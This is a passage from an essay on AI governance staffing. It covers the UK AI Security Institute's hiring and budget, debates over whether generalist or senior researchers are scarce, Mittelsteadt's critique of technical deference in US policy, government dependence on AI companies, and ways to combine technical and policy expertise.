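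A contractor given the original question would have to decide what it meant, and that decision would largely determine the answer. Someone first has to divide it into questions that people can answer, such as "How much worse is a 10-billion-parameter model if its chips combine results every 38 minutes?", which requires an experiment, or "How many suitable chips do private owners have?", which requires a survey. Choosing such questions takes knowledge of both the engineering and the rules at stake. *Some talent needs in AI governance*, which reports the hiring interviews described earlier, found that technical researchers who can do this are especially scarce. However, the interviewer spoke to only two people about technical work, in 2023.

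### Who works for governments

Britain has probably gone furthest in hiring its own specialists. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. They came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. After conversion, the British budget is nearly nine times as large. In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

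These figures are a poor guide to pay. The British budget comes to about £660,000 per employee, so most of it must go on other things, such as computing power. The figures also don't show how many candidates turned the institute down for a higher salary. Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco, but a newspaper profile of the institute will only feature people who accepted.

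The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, has relied partly on outside specialists. Bucknall cites its code of practice for those models as an example of a government doing this instead of building up its own expertise. Reuel and colleagues want the AI Office and the national institutes to do their own research on technical governance as well as run tests. An agency that only runs existing tests will struggle to notice when they are no longer useful.

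Fellowships are a cheaper way for governments to get specialists. In January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* announced that a group of AI specialists would spend a year building tools for transport, national security and other public services. Meta, which develops AI models, provided $1 million. The fellows build software and don't write rules, so the scheme does little for AI governance directly. A year is also short, because a fellow may have to leave soon after learning how a department makes decisions.

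Governments can also lend staff to one another. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a May 2026 agreement that could lead to staff exchanges between the two countries' institutes. Exchanges would spread practical knowledge that is hard to get from published papers, though they would not increase the number of specialists.

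### Whether generalists are scarcer

*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* claims that the field badly needs competent generalists. Its title makes a stronger claim than its summary, which calls generalists only one of the largest gaps. It lists programme managers, operations staff, chiefs of staff, founders, and people who lead organisations or bring newcomers into the field.

Most of these people run organisations. A distiller, who synthesises research, might also be called a generalist, but a shortage of chiefs of staff is not evidence of a shortage of distillers.

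Some evidence points to a different shortage, of senior researchers. MATS Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety research, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. According to the forum page *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, the interviewees lacked senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, also found plenty of young technical researchers and too few senior ones. It found that programmes that bring people into policy were less developed than those for technical research.

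Many generalists also have trouble finding work in the field. Several described this in a June 2026 discussion, *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, where one participant mentioned a new residency meant to help them. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 people, with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, policy and operations, who called moving into the field the most complicated career change they had ever made. If employers were desperate for generalists, experienced ones ought to find jobs fairly easily.

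These accounts are compatible if employers want generalists who already know the field. Founders and leaders are senior by definition, so the shortage may be of experience rather than of any particular type of worker. Green-Lowe's count of researchers and advocates cannot settle this because it measures how many people hold each kind of job, not how many more employers would hire. A lawyer who left a good job after hearing about the shortage of generalists could easily be disappointed.

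### Two paragraphs in 104 pages

Governments might still make bad policy even if they could hire all the technologists they wanted. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, argues that American officials had come to treat AI policy as a job for technologists. He is a computer scientist himself and was then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre.

He accepts that the government needs more technical staff and cites a survey in which 87% of federal leaders thought their agencies had significant gaps in AI resources. But he objects that technologists were filling the top posts and crowding out everyone else. By his count, 22 of the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. Such people can explain how a model works but have no special knowledge of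 copyright, schools or the labour market.

Mittelsteadt's main example is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force. Congress wanted it to study a shared national facility that would give researchers and students computing power and data, because of worries that only large technology companies could afford advanced AI research. Congress required the task force's 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their final report explained in detail how to run the facility, but by his count only two paragraphs in its 104 pages dealt with the problem the facility was meant to solve. Whether high costs keep newcomers out of a market is a question for economists, and he says market research shows that computing costs are usually not a serious barrier. If he is right, the experts planned the facility without checking whether costs were the barrier it was meant to remove.

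The example is weaker than it seems from the page count. Congress had asked about creating a facility, so a detailed plan for one was part of the task force's job. The Biden administration had also given the task force an economist and a non-technical policy expert in supporting roles, so it had access to economic advice. Mittelsteadt doesn't claim that the facility was a bad idea or that the task force failed.

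The economic question also depends on the technical difference between using a model and training one. A small company needs little computing power to use an existing model, but a university would have to spend about $14 million to train one at the European threshold, according to the estimate given earlier. Computing costs could therefore be a minor problem "in most cases", as Mittelsteadt says, and still shut nearly every university out of research on the largest models. An economist who did not know this difference might dismiss a real barrier as confidently as the engineers assumed one.

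The case does support the narrower lesson that somebody should establish whether a problem exists, and for whom, before engineers start designing a solution. An economist in a supporting role may have too little influence to insist on this.

### Advice from the companies

A government without its own experts has the opposite problem, because the companies it regulates are its easiest source of advice. Several of Mittelsteadt's examples show this problem at least as well as the one he describes. In May 2023 President Biden and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, each met the heads of leading AI companies, and senators asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for advice on regulation. Altman proposed licences for powerful models, and legislators in Pennsylvania soon introduced a bill to study the idea.

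These politicians were deferring to people who had a commercial interest as well as technical knowledge. An economist could have told them how licences might protect large companies from competition, and a government computer scientist could have told them whether the tests behind a licence would work. The two worries don't really conflict, because hiring more technologists makes a government less dependent on companies, and the blind spots that Mittelsteadt describes come from hiring only technologists.

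Companies also control much of what outsiders can learn. In his 2025 talk, Bucknall showed results from an index of what AI developers disclose. On average, developers scored 89% for disclosing what their models can do, but only 47% for risks, 31% for measures to reduce those risks, and 15% for the models' effects on society. He suggested that the last score may be low partly because companies don't know what those effects are.

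Britain's institute shows what a government can gain from having its own experts. By May 2026, its experts had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. In April, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public. The institute was the only non-American government body with access to the model for safety testing, and it published its findings within six days.

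But it still needed the company's permission. The institute tests models under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The government also depends on these companies for resources. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that Britain's new programme on AI and biological threats will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. TechUK, which represents the technology industry, describes this as a welcome gift, but it might make officials more reluctant to publish an embarrassing finding about one of the donors. In-house experts help a government judge what a company shows it, but the government needs legal power to compel the company to disclose information.

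### Three ways to combine the knowledge

One option is to hire technical experts and teach them about policy. This suits work such as testing models, which requires engineering, and the British institute's findings are the best evidence for it. The case is weaker for designing policy, as the engineers who delayed the test-ban treaty showed. In a comment on *AI Governance Needs Technical Work*, a software engineer who had moved into policy said that the field involves a lot of translation before anyone can build anything. The engineer also thought technical people should ask who would use their tools, and for what, before offering them to a government.

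Another option is to teach technology to policy staff, who already know the law and their own institution. Mittelsteadt recommends AI training for federal managers and suggests that other agencies copy a State Department trial in which diplomats study one technology for several years in return for credit that may help them get promoted. He gives no results from the trial. Collins became fluent in a technical field as an outsider, but studying the physicists was his job, and few officials could do the same. A course of a few days is more likely to teach officials to follow a briefing than to challenge it.

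In a mixed team, nobody has to master both subjects as long as someone can translate between them. Bucknall stresses that translation has to go both ways, and uses compute thresholds as his example. Engineers propose which computations to count. Policymakers see that each proposal would cover a different set of models, explain that they want to cover only a handful, and ask the engineers to revise the proposals.

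The small distilled model described earlier shows why one exchange isn't enough. An engineer can calculate its training compute with or without the operations that generated its training data, but cannot say which total the law should use. A policymaker who wants the law to cover companies that copy a powerful model's abilities may not realise that neither total measures such copying. The translator has to notice this mismatch between what the engineer can calculate and what the policymaker wants to regulate.

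Most of the evidence for mixed teams is the opinion of people who work in them or recommend them. Collins and Evans's account of the Cumbrian farmers gives some independent support for the idea that only one side has to understand the other, although it describes a failure to combine knowledge. The research-computing task force suggests that adding people from other fields does not help if they have no authority.

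Nobody appears to have compared the three arrangements on the same task. An agency could do so fairly cheaply by asking an engineer with some policy training, an official with some technical training, and a mixed pair to draft the same chip rule, then paying chip designers to look for loopholes in each draft. Without such a test, an agency that can afford only one new post has to work out where its current process fails. If it cannot tell whether a company's test results are sound, it needs an engineer. If it already has engineers but they keep writing reports on questions ministers didn't ask, another engineer will probably do the same.
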